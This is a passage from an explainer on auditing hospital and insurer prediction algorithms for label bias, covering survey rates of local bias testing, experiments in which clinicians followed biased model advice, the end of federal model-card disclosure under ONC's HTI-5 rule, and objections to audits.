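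Pooling data from 40 such hospitals that used the same tool and cut-off would provide 800 known carriers and reduce the margin of error to about 2 points. Each hospital could share totals instead of patient records, although very small totals can still identify people. Pooling wouldn't correct for who gets tested, however. If carriers with good insurance are more likely to be tested, even a large sample will reveal little about the rest, though its estimate for the well-insured will be precise.

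An auditor can test a model without data from carriers by entering the same patient record twice, with and without the variant, and comparing the scores. Critics of the UK liver score did much the same with cancer. This test can show whether a model uses the variant directly, but not whether it infers the variant from early scans or a mother's medical bills.

### Which hospitals test their models

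The latest published figures come from the 2024 hospital survey, which Chang and colleagues analyzed for ONC, the federal office for health information technology. Among hospitals using predictive AI, 82% had tested at least some of their models for accuracy on their own data. Fewer had tested most or all of them, and the rates varied widely.

| Hospitals using predictive AI | Tested all or most models for accuracy | Tested all or most models for bias |
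|---|---|---|
| All | 71% | 57% |
| Part of a hospital system | 76% | 62% |
| Independent | 41% | 31% |
| Urban | 75% | 61% |
| Rural | 60% | 50% |
| Government-owned | 53% | 43% |
| Using the leading health-record vendor | 80% | 64% |
| Using other vendors | 52% | 45% |

Independent hospitals were the least likely to test for bias, but they were also much less likely to use predictive AI (37%, compared with 86% of hospitals in a system). Testing is becoming more thorough. In 2023, only 44% of hospitals had tested all or most of their models for bias.

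These rates rely on hospitals' own answers, and 21% said they didn't know whether anyone had tested for bias. The survey's example of a bias test was comparing false positives across groups such as races. A false positive is normally a prediction that the label later contradicts, so a hospital could run this test on a model that predicts costs without measuring illness.

Hospitals also seem to test models less for uses where label bias is a known danger, such as care management rankings, which are a form of outpatient follow-up. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that, in the 2023 survey, hospitals using models to predict inpatients' risks were more likely to test them locally than those using models for outpatient follow-up or billing.

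The American Hospital Association's *2025 AHA Annual Survey Information Technology Supplement* (2025) included a question on how many of a hospital's AI tools come with information about their development and testing. The answers may reveal more, but they don't appear to have been published. Richwine and colleagues analyzed other parts of the survey but give no testing rates.

### Do reviewers notice a biased recommendation?

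Doctors corrected little of the bias in the commercial cost algorithm, but enrollment records can't show how much they relied on the score. Experiments can measure how AI predictions affect clinicians' decisions. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases of acute respiratory failure, with X-rays and test results. Without AI, the clinicians' diagnoses were 73.0% accurate. Predictions from a standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, while predictions from deliberately biased models lowered it by 11.3 points. One of the biased models predicted heart failure whenever a patient was obese.

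Some clinicians also saw which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model. The biased model still lowered their accuracy by 9.1 points, which was not a statistically significant improvement over seeing no explanation. These clinicians had enough information to spot the errors but often followed the model anyway.

The form of a biased model's advice may affect whether people act on the bias. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) asked 438 clinicians and 516 other people whether to send medical help or the police to a mental health crisis. Without AI advice, their choices showed no racial or religious bias. When a biased model recommended what to do, both groups chose the police more often for African-American or Muslim men. When the model only flagged a risk of violence, their choices stayed unbiased.

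Both experiments used invented situations, and people may take more care with real patients. But reviewing a care management ranking is also harder, because the patients it harms never reach the reviewer. The commercial system gave doctors no prompt for anyone below the 55th percentile. A doctor who reviews the retired man's file will see a sick person who could use a nurse, but the file won't show that the hotel cleaner was ranked too low.

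A hospital could improve on this by having doctors assess a random sample of patients, including some with low scores, without seeing the scores. Their ratings would also give the auditor a measure of need that doesn't depend on the label.

Nobody appears to have run a comparable experiment with insurance reviewers. Early figures from Texas in Medicare's WISeR pilot suggest that physicians overturn many refusals, but they don't show whether physicians are equally likely to do so for poor patients. Appeals can't provide that evidence either, because patients contest only a small share of denials.

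### Who can see inside a purchased tool?

To audit a purchased tool, a hospital needs to know what the tool predicts. ONC (2024) introduced a federal disclosure rule for predictive tools in certified health-record software. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) explains that from January 2025, developers had to give users 31 pieces of information about each tool, including its intended use, known risks, training data and performance. They also had to manage the tool's risks.

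Both duties are about to end. ONC finalized its HTI-5 rule on October 26, 2026, and *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that it eliminates these "model cards". The rule takes effect on December 27, 60 days after its publication, and some parts follow on January 1, 2027 (ONC, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, 2026). The final rule removes 14 of the 60 certification criteria instead of the 34 ONC originally proposed, but it still drops the model cards.

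The disclosure rule applied only to tools supplied as part of certified software, according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026). Richwine and colleagues found that in 2025, 68% of hospitals using predictive AI had models from other companies and 55% had models they developed themselves. The rule probably would not have covered a cost predictor bought separately from an insurer's subsidiary. Section 1557 still requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that could discriminate, so they will have to use their contracts to obtain the information the model cards provided.

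Hospitals and patients have no such access to an insurer's tools, but state insurance regulators can demand documents when they examine a company. In 2026, a group of states began piloting the AI Systems Evaluation Tool, a set of questions from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners. It covers how much AI an insurer uses, how the company governs it, details of its high-risk models, and the data they use. The questions could help an examiner find a problem with a model's label, but only if the examiner asks why the company chose that label and compares it with patients' needs. Regulators generally keep examination files confidential, so outside researchers may never see the answers.

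### Objections to audits and disclosure

Developers object to the work that disclosure requires. ONC estimated in its *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Information Session* (2025) that its proposed changes to certification would save developers more than 1.4 million hours of work in the first year, or about 4,000 hours each. That estimate covers the whole original proposal, so it doesn't show how much work the model cards take. The agency also argued that the cards had no demonstrated clinical benefit, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. The cards may be of little use to a doctor in the middle of an appointment, but they are much more useful to a hospital deciding whether to buy or audit a tool.

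Cost is a stronger objection to local audits. The University of Minnesota reports that hospitals with more money and technical expertise were more likely to evaluate their models, and a small rural hospital may have no one who can do it. Pooled audits would spread the expense and give small hospitals more patients to compare. A hospital can also audit the tools used to decide who gets scarce care first and its billing software later.

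An auditor needs each patient's score, the name of the label and a separate measure of need, but not the source code, though companies may object that an audit would expose trade secrets. The researchers who exposed the problem in the commercial algorithm finished their analysis before contacting its manufacturer. Source code matters more when an outsider wants to know why a tool produced a particular result, as the plaintiffs do in the nH Predict lawsuit.

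Many organizations also lack data on race and income. Obermeyer and colleagues recommend collecting race data where possible. Otherwise, an auditor can estimate race from surnames and addresses, and link addresses to census figures on neighborhood income. These estimates are often wrong about individuals but are suitable for comparing groups, though the errors tend to make differences look smaller. Suppose Black patients at the cut-off have, on average, one more chronic condition than White patients. If 20% of the people in each estimated group belong to the other, and the errors are unrelated to illness, the auditor will find a difference of only 0.6. A difference found with estimated data is therefore good reason to investigate, but a small one doesn't prove that the ranking is fair.
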